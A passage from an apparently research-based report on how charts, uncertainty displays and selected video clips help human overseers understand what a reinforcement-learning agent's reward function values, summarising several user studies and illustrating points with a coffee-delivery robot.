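The 20% comes entirely from one person. If one more person in that group had found weights that worked, the average would have been about 40%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.08. The sample was small because experts in reinforcement learning are hard to recruit, but the result should be treated as promising until a larger study is done.

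The table also shows that similar scores can go with very different behavior. One reward with a TAC of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 always did. The reward that scored 0.73 but produced landings only 17% of the time gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That matches the goal fairly well, but Muslimani and colleagues note that current algorithms struggle to learn from such infrequent rewards. TAC measures how a reward ranks existing trajectories, but an agent trained on that reward may never learn to produce the best ones.

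### Behavior outside the ranked pairs

The score depends on which trajectories the person compares. Suppose the coffee robot's owner never wants coffee near the laptop but compares only two trips, one across the rug and one by the hallway. The owner prefers the shorter trip across the rug, and the robot's reward is also higher for that trip, so the TAC is 1. It would be 1 whether the laptop's weight were −6, 0 or +50, because neither trip passes the laptop. Yet with a weight of −6, the robot would carry the cup straight past the laptop in the same flat.

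To reduce this risk, the researchers recommend comparing trajectories that differ in kind. They took theirs from agents they had trained only partly or on different rewards, so the trajectories included failures as well as successes. To test how many trajectories were needed in Hungry-Thirsty, they scored 54 reward functions with small sets and with a set of 1,200. The scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from the full set, and the scores from 25 had an average correlation of 0.93. But the game takes place on a 4 × 4 grid, and an agent in a larger environment can fail in many more ways.

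If someone adjusts a reward's weights until it matches the expert on 15 pairs, a high score on those pairs is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right. An overseer should ask for the score on pairs not used in the tuning. The display could then show "agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 new pairs", followed by clips of the other three and a list of situations that none of the pairs covered. If that list included the laptop, the coffee robot's owner would at least know to ask for a trip that passes it.

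## Charts of reward components and of uncertainty

A chart can split the reward for a single decision into parts, whereas a summary score reduces a whole reward function to one number. The parts show an overseer the gains and losses the system predicts for each option. Charts can also show the uncertainty in each learned weight, which none of the displays described so far do.

### Reward-decomposition bars

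Many agents estimate, for each action open to them, the total reward they will collect from then on. Researchers write this estimate as Q(s, a), for action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. If the designer has sorted the rewards into types, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type. These add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

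Reward-decomposition bars plot the terms on the right, with one set of bars per action. Suppose the coffee robot also earns 20 points for delivering the coffee. At the kitchen door, its bars would have these heights:

| Route | Delivery | Steps | Rug | Laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the laptop | +20 | −4 | 0 | −6 | 10 |
| Across the rug | +20 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 8 |
| Around by the hallway | +20 | −16 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

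Each bar shows a weight already multiplied by the number of steps it applies to, so readers don't have to do the multiplication. The bars can still mislead, because the tallest one, the 20 points for delivery, is the same on every route and doesn't affect the choice. A chart of the differences between two routes would leave it out. Compared with crossing the rug, passing the laptop loses 2 fewer points for steps and 6 fewer for the rug, but 6 more for the laptop, so it scores 2 points higher.

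Bars like these describe only one decision in one flat. They also require someone to name the reward types in advance, so a reward model that gives each response a single score has no components to plot. The bar heights are the agent's predictions, which can be wrong even when the reward function is right.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of the agent's input that influenced a prediction. One way to make a map is to change a single thing in the input, such as removing the laptop, and record how much the predicted reward changes:

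Δ = |Q′ − Q|

Q is the original prediction and Q′ is the prediction after the change. Brighter colors on the map mark larger values of Δ. If the program removes the laptop, the laptop bar for the first route goes from −6 to 0, so Δ is 6 and the laptop appears in a bright color on the map.

The vertical lines in the formula mean that the map doesn't show the direction of the change. If the robot earned 6 points for passing the laptop instead of losing them, the laptop would be just as bright. An overseer could learn from the map that the laptop matters, but not whether the robot avoids laptops or seeks them out.

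### What 124 people learned from bars and maps

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested both displays on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a simple game and had to attack one of the objects on a map. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harming friends. The researchers wrote this reward themselves, so the experiment is direct evidence about a specified reward, but not about one learned from people.

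One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. With six reward types and four possible targets, the screen could show up to 24 bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation assigned to their group. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four points, such as whether the person had understood that the agent maximizes its score.

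Only the group with both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from bars alone. Overall, people who saw bars, with or without maps, did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars helped people notice that the agent tried to maximize its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen bars. Maps may have helped people notice that the agent changed its behavior when it was close to dying, but the evidence is weak. Of the 15 people who mentioned this change, 10 had seen maps, compared with half of all participants.

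#### A flaw that most readers missed

The agent had a flaw that matters for oversight. Its bars often showed heavy predicted losses from harming friends, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. It had learned its predictions while it was still making occasional random moves, some of which hit friends, and the predictions still included those accidents after the random moves stopped.

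All eight people who described this flaw had seen the bars. But about 62 people saw bars, so most people who saw the evidence didn't report it. The coffee robot could have the same problem. If it sometimes stumbled toward the laptop during training, its chart might show a laptop penalty for the hallway route, which goes nowhere near the laptop. A reader could think that the route itself incurs the penalty, or that the robot gives the laptop more weight than it does.

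#### Predicting the next move

Bars helped with some predictions but not others. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, and none of the six reward types was for tanks. In the three decisions that involved an enemy tank, both groups that saw bars predicted the agent's choice more accurately than both groups that didn't. But 77% of all participants predicted one of these decisions incorrectly, many because they expected the agent to protect a friendly city from the tank.

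In another decision, the agent attacked a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Nobody who had seen only bars predicted this. In three further decisions, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. One participant who saw no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who had both displays, tried to consider the agent's own health, which objects were friends and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

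Participants made each prediction before they saw the bars for that decision, so their scores reflect what they had learned about the agent from earlier charts. An overseer who can see the current bars has an easier task, because the agent will choose the action with the highest total.

#### The cost in attention

Many people who saw bars predicted the agent's action by imagining what its next bars would look like. One person expected a target to bring the most points for both damage and destruction, and so to have the tallest bars. People who saw only bars were also the least likely to mention the current state of the game when they explained their predictions. The chart may have drawn their attention away from the map, which held information they needed.

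People who saw bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only maps (Hedges' g = 0.54, a moderate difference), and people who saw both found the task harder still. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that people with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, having both displays also added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone.

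Some of this overload came from the design. People with both displays could look at four rows of maps, one for each possible target, while people with maps alone saw only one row. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people call up explanations when they want them. That would help with easy decisions, such as the four that at least 75% of people predicted correctly without any explanation. It would help less with a flaw like the one in the agent's predictions, because people had no reason to look for it.

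### Axes that exaggerate a difference

A bar chart can make a small difference look large if its axis starts close to the values it shows. *Raincloud plots*, a tutorial on plotting data, lists this among the common criticisms of bar charts. The usual remedy is to start the axis at zero, but that isn't enough for total rewards, because adding the same bonus to every route changes the ratios between the bars without changing the preferences they describe. Without the delivery bonus, the coffee robot's three routes total −10, −12 and −16, and the hallway looks 1.6 times as bad as the laptop route. With the bonus, the totals are 10, 8 and 4, and the hallway looks less than half as good.

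Zero has a meaning for a single component, since a rug bar of 0 means the robot never touches the rug. For totals, a designer can plot the differences between options on the same scale for every decision. Otherwise, software that stretches each chart to fill the screen will make a gap of 0.2 points look as large as a gap of 20.

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) measured how much the axis matters. They asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Because slides varied a lot, the special boulder would win only 57% of the time, so renting it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone maximizing their average winnings.

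One chart showed the two averages on an axis from 99 to 105 meters, and people who saw it offered 88 Ice Dollars on average. When the axis ran from 70 to 130 meters, which covered nearly all individual slides, the average offer fell to 70. That was still four times what the boulder was worth, and people's estimates of the chance of winning improved only slightly.

### Bars that show averages

Reward-decomposition bars show expected rewards, which are averages over what might happen. Suppose visitors sometimes block the coffee robot's usual detour, so that on one trip in ten it has to pass the laptop and loses 6 points. The laptop bar is then 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. It would look the same if the robot lost 0.6 points on every trip, so an owner who sees only the bar may never learn that the robot passes the laptop on one trip in ten.

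When a bar shows an average, readers also tend to think that values inside the bar are more likely than values just beyond its end, although outcomes usually fall on both sides of an average. Researchers call this within-the-bar bias, and Hofman and colleagues avoided bar charts in their experiments because of it. If the bias also affects bars that hang down from zero, readers of a penalty bar will underestimate how often the loss is worse than the bar shows. The laptop bar ends at −0.6, but the only possible results are 0 and −6, and −6 is far beyond the end of the bar.

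### Icon arrays and charts that leave out cases

An icon array would show the laptop problem more clearly. It could have 100 cups, one per trip, with 10 colored to show how many trips go past the laptop. A caption could give the penalty for each of those trips.

The arrangement of icons in a chart can affect how well people compare risks. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 people to choose between two imaginary cancer treatments that differed only in the risk of one side effect, 16% against 14%. Among people with higher numeracy, 85% chose the better treatment when the colored icons were grouped in a still array, 77% when the icons were scattered, and 68% when people had to press a button that reshuffled them. Among people with lower numeracy, about 75% chose correctly, with no significant difference between versions.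 None of the eight animated versions did significantly better than the still, grouped one.

Even in the grouped array, a gap of two icons was hard to see. Only 65% of the more numerate group and 47% of the less numerate group correctly identified which treatment had the higher risk of the side effect. An overseer comparing two similar reward functions would therefore need the numbers next to the icons.

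A simpler chart might show only the affected cases. If retraining reduces trips past the laptop from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100, bars of 4 and 2 will make the improvement look dramatic, while two arrays of 100 cups will make it look minor. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people understood displays better when the displays showed the whole group at risk as well as the people affected. The full array is therefore safer for judging how common a problem is, although it may make a rare but serious problem look unimportant.

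Leaving out cases causes a different error when an overseer wants to know whether a feature affects behavior at all. Suppose the robot slowed down on 18 of the 24 trips when it passed a plant. A chart of only those 18 trips would suggest that the plant made it slow down. But if it also slowed down on 6 of the 8 trips without a plant, the rate was 75% either way, and the plant made no difference.

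Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, gave 256 people the same figures in a story about a headache remedy. Of the 24 patients who took it, 18 recovered, and so did 6 of the 8 who didn't. Participants then rated the remedy's effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| Format | Average rating (correct answer: 0) |
|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 59 |
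| Table with numbers | 54 |
| Table with icons | 45 |
| Frequency tree | 40 |

A frequency tree is a diagram that splits patients into those who took the remedy and those who didn't, then splits each group by whether they recovered. It probably helped because it shows the two recovery rates side by side. In another study by the same team, people who saw trees were more likely to reason in sophisticated ways than people who saw tables. But an average rating of 40 for a useless remedy is still a large error. The averages for icons and trees also combine people who saw that the remedy did nothing with people who were as badly misled as anyone.

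### When the learner is unsure of a weight

The charts so far treat the reward function as known. But many reward functions can fit the same data, so a careful learner will keep a range of candidates and judge how plausible each one is. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of weights w after seeing data D is

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

P(w) is how plausible the weights seemed beforehand, and P(D | w) is how well they predict the data. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each weight then has a distribution instead of a single value.

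In the flat with the laptop and the stack of papers, the demonstrations show only that the two weights add up to −6. A learner whose prior favors weights near zero might have a bell-shaped distribution for the laptop's weight, centered on −3 with a standard deviation of 3. The papers' weight is then −6 minus the laptop's. The laptop's weight is probably negative but has a 16% chance of being positive, which would matter once the papers were gone.

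Developers can get a rough picture of this uncertainty in reward models by training several on the same data, as Banerjee and colleagues did with ten, and plotting all their scores.

#### Two kinds of error bar

An error bar is a line that marks a range around an average. It can show how much individual values vary or how precise the estimate of the average is, and these ranges can differ greatly. In the boulder experiments, individual slides typically varied by 30 meters either way, while the average of 1,000 slides was accurate to about 1 meter. Hofman and colleagues call the wide range a prediction interval and the narrow one a confidence interval.

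In their first experiment, 1,743 people saw one kind or the other:

| Error bars | Estimated chance of winning (correct: 57%) | Average offer (worth: 17.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |

People shown the narrow bars saw two ranges that didn't overlap and concluded that the special boulder would almost always win. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the gap between the average offers but didn't remove it (54 against 72). In a second experiment with 1,830 people, some saw a much better boulder, which would win 76% of the time. Estimates rose by only 3 percentage points among people shown confidence intervals, compared with 10 among those shown prediction intervals.

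A designer could easily make the same mistake with a learned weight. Learning algorithms often represent a distribution by drawing a large sample of candidates, say 1,000. For the laptop, 95% of the candidates would lie between about −8.9 and 2.9. But a plotting program that draws a confidence interval for their average would show −3.2 to −2.8. That range is far from zero, so the robot would appear certain to avoid laptops. Drawing more candidates would narrow the interval without adding any information about the laptop.

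#### Quantile dotplots

A quantile dotplot divides a distribution into equally likely slices and draws one dot at each slice's value, stacking dots that fall close together. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance, so the reader can count dots instead of judging an area. For the laptop's weight, 3 of the 20 dots would lie above zero, which gives a 15% chance that the weight is positive, close to the exact 16%.

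In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people use a simulated phone app to decide when to leave for a bus. Participants earned coins for time spent on something enjoyable and lost coins for waiting at the stop, and the coins counted toward a real bonus. Each person used one of ten displays to make up to 40 decisions and learned the outcome after each decision.

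By the end, people who saw dotplots with 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average. This was 5 percentage points higher than for people who saw only a predicted arrival time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points), and their choices were also more consistent. People did nearly as well with cumulative plots, which are curves that show the chance, at each time, that the bus has yet to arrive. They did less well with interval plots and ordinary density curves.

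How well text worked depended on which probability it gave. A sentence giving the time after which the bus had an 85% chance of arriving was hardly better than no information about uncertainty, while sentences based on 60% or 99% came close to the better charts. The choice of probability also matters for the laptop. A reader told only that the weight has a 16% chance of being positive would not learn how likely the robot is to linger by the laptop. The robot loses 1 point with each step, so it would linger only if the weight were above 1, and the chance of that is 9%. A reader can estimate both probabilities from the same dotplot.

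Fernandes and colleagues also mention earlier research in which dotplots lost their advantage when there were too many dots for the space. Their own participants improved with practice, which is a more serious concern for oversight because an overseer may see only a few such charts and may not find out for months whether a judgment was right.

#### Displays that cycle through possibilities

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the distribution. For the coffee robot, one frame might show −5 for the laptop and −1 for the papers, the next −2 and −4, and a third +1 and −7. In about 16 of every 100 frames, the laptop's bar would point upward.

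Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, compared these animations with error bars covering 95% of individual values and with violin plots, which are wider where values are more common. Each display went to 96 people, who answered questions about chemicals in vials of seawater, such as how often a vial held more of chemical B than of chemical A. The table gives the average size of their errors, in percentage points:

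| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is A beyond a threshold? | 12% or 88% | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| How often is B larger than A? | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| The same, when A and B rise and fall together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| How often is B the largest of three? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

The first row is the closest match to the laptop's weight, because asking whether a weight is positive means comparing one quantity with a threshold of zero. The animation had no advantage in that row. With any of the three displays, people's errors were about as large as the smaller of the two correct answers, so an overseer could easily mistake a 16% chance for 5% or 30%.

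The animation helped most with comparing quantities, especially when they varied together. Error bars and violin plots don't show whether quantities vary together. This omission would account for an error of 26 points in the third row, because the correct answer would have been 59% if the chemicals had been unrelated, but the actual errors were more than twice as large.

Hofman and colleagues also tested animations, but found them no better than prediction intervals. Their result may differ from that of Hullman and colleagues partly because the two studies measured accuracy differently. Hofman and colleagues compared each group's average answer with the truth, so guesses that were too high and too low could cancel out. Hullman and colleagues averaged the size of each person's error, which prevents this.

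A chart for the coffee robot should show how its weights are linked. Separate error bars for the laptop and the papers would both run from −8.9 to 2.9, and a reader might conclude that both weights could be positive, or that the total penalty for passing the two together is unknown. In the animation, one bar falls whenever the other rises, because the two weights add up to −6 in every candidate. The blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* notes that showing such joint probabilities without animation could take many separate charts. Animated draws are therefore useful here, whereas most of the animated health graphics moved without adding anything a still picture couldn't show.

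#### A weight that could be positive or negative

The experiments on uncertainty displays used boulders, buses and seawater, and none of them asked people to judge a reward. The nearest direct evidence is Merker and colleagues' small study, in which the robot named its uncertain feature in words. The last column of this table is therefore a set of predictions for the laptop's weight:

| Display | What it shows | Likely reading |
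|---|---|---|
| Plain bar | −3 | The robot avoids laptops |
| Confidence interval for the average | −3.2 to −2.8 | The robot certainly avoids laptops |
| Interval covering 95% of candidates | −8.9 to 2.9 | The weight could be positive, but it is unclear how likely that is |
| Quantile dotplot | 3 of 20 dots above zero | There is about a 15% chance that it is positive |
| Cumulative plot | 16% at zero | The same, for readers who understand the curve |
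| Animated draws | The bar points up in about 1 frame in 6 | A positive weight is possible, and goes with a heavier penalty for papers |

Hullman and colleagues note that some people wrongly assume every value within an error bar is equally likely. About a quarter of the wide interval lies above zero, so these readers would put the chance of a positive weight at 25% instead of 16%.

Any display centered near zero could also lead readers to confuse an uncertain weight with a small one. An owner who sees that the interval includes zero may conclude that laptops have little effect on the robot and approve the reward, even though most of the candidate weights would have a strong effect in a flat without the papers. A dotplot makes this easier to see, because only 3 of the 20 dots lie within one point of zero. The caption could add that no demonstration has included the laptop without the papers,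 so the owner knows that moving the papers and demonstrating another trip would settle the matter.

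## Demonstrations and contrasting examples of behavior

An overseer can watch a recording of a robot without doing any arithmetic, but the recording shows only what the robot does, not why. The overseer has to infer the robot's values from its behavior, as a learning algorithm infers a person's values from demonstrations. The conclusion depends heavily on which recordings the overseer sees.

### One detour, two explanations

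Suppose a delivery robot starts at the left of this small grid and has to reach the destination on the right:

| | | Charger | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot** | | **Mud** | | **Destination** |

The straight route takes four steps and crosses the mud. The robot goes through the top row instead, which takes six. Most viewers would conclude that it avoids mud, but it might ignore mud and earn points for charging its battery. If the robot loses 1 point per step, both explanations work:

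| What is on the grid | Mud −3, charging 0 | Mud 0, charging +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mud and charger | Detour (−6 against −7) | Detour (−3 against −4) |
| Mud only | Detour (−6 against −7) | Straight (−4 against −6) |
| Charger only | Straight (−4 against −6) | Detour (−3 against −4) |

The robot takes this detour whenever the penalty for mud and the bonus for charging add up to more than the 2 points it loses by taking two extra steps. Even a robot that gained a point in the mud would take the detour if charging earned it 4, so watching the same recording again won't help. A recording without the charger would show the viewer whether the robot still avoids the mud.

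It would not show how large the penalty is, however, because any penalty above 2 points produces the same detour. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) explains how another recording can set an upper limit. The robot loses 3 points for mud and 1 for each step. After seeing it take two extra steps to avoid one patch, a viewer might expect it to take four extra steps around a barrier of two patches. But the robot goes straight through, because it has to enter only one patch and so loses 3 points instead of 4. This contradicts the viewer's expectation and so shows them that the penalty is worth between two and four steps.

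### Clips chosen with a model of the viewer

A program can search for the short clips that will teach a viewer most about a reward function. To do this, it needs a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) compared several such models using a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's reward function weighs features such as distance from another car, acceleration and progress toward its goal. From 21,216 traffic situations, the program picked those in which the car's driving should most increase the viewer's belief in the true weights.

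One model assumes that viewers reason perfectly and reject any weights under which the car's driving would be even slightly less than optimal. For such a viewer, a single clip was enough. The model that worked best with real people is more forgiving. It assumes that a viewer still considers the weights w possible as long as

(1/T) Σ ‖sₜ(w) − sₜ‖ ≤ τ

Here sₜ is the car's state (such as its position and speed) at moment t of the clip, and sₜ(w) is the state it would have been in if it had driven optimally for the weights w. T is the number of moments, and τ is a tolerance. Viewers therefore reject weights only if those weights would have produced driving that looks clearly different from the clip.

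After watching the clips, participants saw six new situations with four possible trajectories each. For each situation, they picked the trajectory that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer earned the confidence rating as points, and a wrong answer lost the same number. Among the 161 people who passed an attention check, those who saw the clips chosen with the forgiving model scored significantly better than those who saw the single clip (p = 0.025). This comparison favors the model because the researchers had picked it as the best of five. The model's clips had no significant advantage over eight clips from random situations, which another 28 people watched (p = 0.23).

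Viewers' scores had almost no relation to the number of clips they saw (r = 0.03), but were related to how varied the clips were. On tests where merging behind another car was correct, viewers who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one did worse than those who had seen neither. They seemed to assume that the car would always do what they had seen it do. The coffee robot's owner could make the same mistake unless one of the clips shows a trip with the laptop moved.

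Huang and colleagues then tested, with 53 more people, whether it helped to make sure the clips covered every strategy. Clips chosen both for coverage and with the forgiving model did better than random clips, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random clips that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than ordinary random clips.

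#### The most informative clips can be too hard

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measures how informative a clip is by how much it narrows the range of feature weights that could explain it. Across two studies, 162 people watched clips from simple grid games and then looked for the best routes through new grids. They were told which features earned or lost points, so they only had to work out how much each one mattered. An overseer who hasn't been told that charging earns points has a harder task.

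In the study of how much information to show, 54 people saw two or three clips per game. They found the best route in 61% of tests after seeing the clips that were most informative in theory, and in 65% and 67% after seeing less informative ones. The differences were not significant, but people also rated the theoretically most informative clips as the least informative. A clip that an ideal reasoner needs to see only once may be too dense for a person to learn from.

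In the other study, 108 people saw five clips per game. Showing the clips from easy to hard worked no better than showing them from hard to easy. People solved 45% of the hardest tests when the clips had little clutter and looked alike except for the detail that changed the route, compared with 31% when the clips were cluttered and dissimilar. These simpler clips had no effect on easier tests, and people reported more mental effort with them, which the researchers hadn't expected. A designer could apply this to the coffee robot by showing the same flat twice with only the laptop moved.

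Some participants didn't try to infer the rewards. One described the main effort as "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage". Memorizing can work well in familiar situations, but it gives the viewer no way to predict what will happen when the situation changes. Comments about working out the rewards were more common, although the tutorial may have encouraged this by explaining how the features combine into a score.

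Lee and colleagues (2022) had the program track a viewer's probable beliefs and choose clips that would contradict them, such as one of the robot going straight through the mud. They tested this on 216 people and excluded four for unusually poor results. Compared with the earlier method, the new clips raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83%. The overall effect was not significant, and people found the new clips more tiring. The researchers suggest that the early clips may have differed too much from what people expected.

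The researchers counted a test as easy if many of the reward functions a viewer might still believe in would lead to the right route. People solved 86% of the easy tests but only 40% of the hard ones. An overseer who correctly predicts a robot's next ten ordinary trips may therefore have only a rough idea of its reward weights.

### Summaries of decisive moments

Another approach is to show the moments when the agent's choice matters most, without modeling what the viewer will infer. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a widely used method of this kind to help people choose between agents and decide when an agent can work unsupervised. The program watches the agent for many runs and scores each state by the difference between the agent's best and worst options:

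I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is again the agent's predicted total reward for taking action a in state s. The program then makes a short video of the moments around each of the highest-scoring states. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids choosing states that look alike.

A later version of the score uses the gap between the best and second-best options. The choice of formula can change which clips an overseer sees. Suppose the coffee robot's flat has a landing at the top of some stairs:

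| Place | Predicted totals for the robot's options | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen door | 10, 8, 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Landing | 10 (go on), 9 (wait), −40 (fall down the stairs) | 50 | 1 |

With the original formula, the summary would show the robot walking safely past the stairs, because a fall would be so harmful. With the later one, it would show the robot at the kitchen door, where it has to weigh the laptop against the rug. The second summary would be much more useful to someone who wants to know what the robot values.

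According to *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), summaries of behavior have improved people's ability to assess agents' capabilities. Assessing capability is different from working out an agent's objective, since a viewer can recognize a skilled player without knowing which rewards it pursues. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps in a study using Pacman. Participants compared the agents' performance and described the agents' strategies, but the maps added little.

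#### Adding reward-decomposition bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward-decomposition bars, which split an action's predicted value by type of reward. One study used a highway driving game, with 127 participants after screening, and another used Pacman, with 159. Each participant saw either moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly sampled moments from the agent's runs. The random moments tend to be typical. Both kinds were shown either as short videos or as still pictures with bars.

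The researchers trained agents with different priorities. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

Bars improved the answers in both games. In Pacman, HIGHLIGHTS videos led to better answers than videos of typical moments (p = 0.002), but they made no significant difference in the highway game, perhaps because the driving agents had few ways to behave differently. Across all agents, combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars was not significantly better than showing bars for typical moments.

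The combination may have helped when two priorities were close. The table shows how many people gave the correct answer for two such pairs:

| Display | Highway: speeding up over changing lanes | Pacman: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of typical moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Typical moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

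These groups are small, and the researchers picked out the two cases after seeing the results. Still, the low figures are informative because they fall below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. Most people who watched only videos of typical moments came away with a wrong idea of the agent's priority, rather than simply failing to learn it.

The bars had an advantage in the Pacman study because the researchers had worked out what each agent preferred by watching full games and examining its predicted values, which are the numbers the bars display. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. The task tested only feature understanding, so it can't show whether people with bars could predict an agent's next move. The two groups also differed in more than the bars, since people with bars saw pictures and people without them saw videos.

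One of the Pacman agents shows why an overseer might need to see behavior as well as reward weights. It earned 1 point for each normal pill, 5 for each power pill and at least 20 for each blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. A person who had read only the list of points would probably have ranked its priorities in reverse.

### What viewers of a few clips will miss

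Research on gambles suggests that people who watch a few clips of an AI system will underestimate its rare behavior. People tend to give an unlikely large loss more weight than its probability justifies when they read a description of the gamble, but too little weight when they learn about the gamble by drawing sample outcomes. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. It arises partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes.

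The same is true of clips. In the earlier example, visitors forced the coffee robot past the laptop on one trip in ten. The table shows how likely a random selection of trips is to leave out such an event altogether:

| How often it happens | 5 clips | 8 clips | 20 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of trips | 59% | 43% | 12% |
| 2% of trips | 90% | 85% | 67% |

Septon and colleagues showed five moments per agent in Pacman and eight on the highway. An overseer would need 29 random clips to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10 event at least once, and 149 clips for a 1-in-50 event. If the robot passes the laptop on one trip in ten, an owner who watches five clips will probably not see it happen. If the owner then approves the robot and it makes one trip a day, it will pass the laptop about 36 times a year.

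A small set of clips can also make a behavior look more common than it is. If the robot passes the laptop in 10% of all clips, about a third of random sets of five would include exactly one such clip, making the rate look like 20%.

HIGHLIGHTS is more likely to include a rare event if the robot's choice matters a lot at that moment. But the viewer then can't tell that the event is rare, and might reject a robot that is nearly always careful. With a caption such as "this happens on about 10 trips in 100", the viewer would see the event and also learn how often it happens. The gamble studies support adding a caption only indirectly, and none of the experiments on clips tested it.

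More random clips of the same flat won't correct the mistake that Huang and colleagues observed. Their viewers hadn't seen one of the car's strategies and would have needed a different traffic situation to see it. A set of clips for an overseer should therefore include both unusual situations and enough ordinary trips to reveal what sometimes goes wrong.

### Pairs of clips with their rewards

Showing what a robot could have done instead can make it easier for viewers to infer what it has learned to value. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) pairs a clip of the agent's behavior with an alternative that starts from the same point, and shows the average reward for each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets 4 points, and a car that swerves toward the other lane gets 2.

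A viewer could conclude that the reward function penalizes swerving, but it might instead penalize being close to the other lane, since the two examples differ in both respects. A useful contrast changes as little as possible, and their program favors alternatives that stay close to the original. It also favors large differences in reward, important starting points, short clips, plausible behavior and pairs that differ from those already shown.

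The program's main search method also gives both clips the same length. This is important because the display shows average reward per step, whereas the agent maximizes the total. For complete trips by the coffee robot, the averages would be seriously misleading:

| Route | Steps | Total reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the laptop | 4 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Across the rug | 6 | −12 | −2 |
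| Around by the hallway | 16 | −16 | −1 |

The hallway has the best average but the worst total, so a reader who relies on the last column would expect the robot to take its least preferred route.

The evidence for these pairs comes only from a simulated reader. The researchers used a reward function that an algorithm had learned from demonstrations of rescuing people from a burning building. They trained a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and tested how well it predicted the rewards of new clips. Its predictions were much better than those of a network trained on randomly generated pairs, but their correlation with the real rewards was at most 0.60, so the network still missed part of what the function rewarded.

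A person would see far fewer than 800 pairs and couldn't track 46 features at once. The network also gained little from shorter clips, which people might find much easier to compare. Wehner and colleagues say that their results don't show whether the pairs would help people.

### Asking about a chosen situation

The methods so far leave the choice of examples to a program. An overseer who suspects a particular mistake could instead ask about a situation that would expose it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *REVEALE*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned from drivers who always stopped for people walking dogs. No demonstration included a dog on its own, so the car could have learned any of these rules:

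| What the car stops for | What it does when it meets a dog alone |
|---|---|
| People, with or without dogs | Might not stop |
| People accompanied by dogs | Might not stop |
| People or dogs | Stops |
| Any object, even a plastic bag | Stops |

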